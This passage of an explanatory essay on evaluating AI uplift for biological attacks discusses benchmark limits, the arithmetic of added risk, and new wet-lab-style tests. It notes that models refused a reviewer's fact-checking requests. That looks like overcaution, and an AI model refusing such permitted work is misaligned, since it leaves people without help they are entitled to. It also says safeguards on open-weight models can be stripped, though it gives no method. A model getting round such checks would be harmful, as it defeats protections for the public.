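A knowledge benchmark measures none of these three quantities. The novice trial estimates something like the ratio of $p_1$ to $p_0$, but for separate steps with harmless materials. Even if its figure of 1.42 applied to a real attack, the added probability per attempt would be $0.42\,p_0$. That is about 4 in 1,000 if $p_0$ is 1 in 100, and about 4 in 10 million if $p_0$ is 1 in a million. The added risk therefore depends heavily on $p_0$, which no AI test can supply.

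Safeguards also create a gap between what a model knows and what a user can get from it. When Turner used AI agents to check the facts in his review, he got refusals from nearly every model he tried, so he did the checking himself. Someone with an open-weight model and the skill to remove its safeguards would have avoided these refusals.

Developers are moving towards tests that look more like laboratory work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a benchmark of 100 routine tasks. It uses raw experimental data because the tidy charts in scientific papers can leave out the ambiguity of real results. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI also reported a simulation by Sequitur Research, in which the model had to plan and run several weeks of genetic work on three harmless organisms and recover from its own mistakes. According to the system card,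 as quoted by Turner, OpenAI does not yet have a threshold for concerning uplift on that test.
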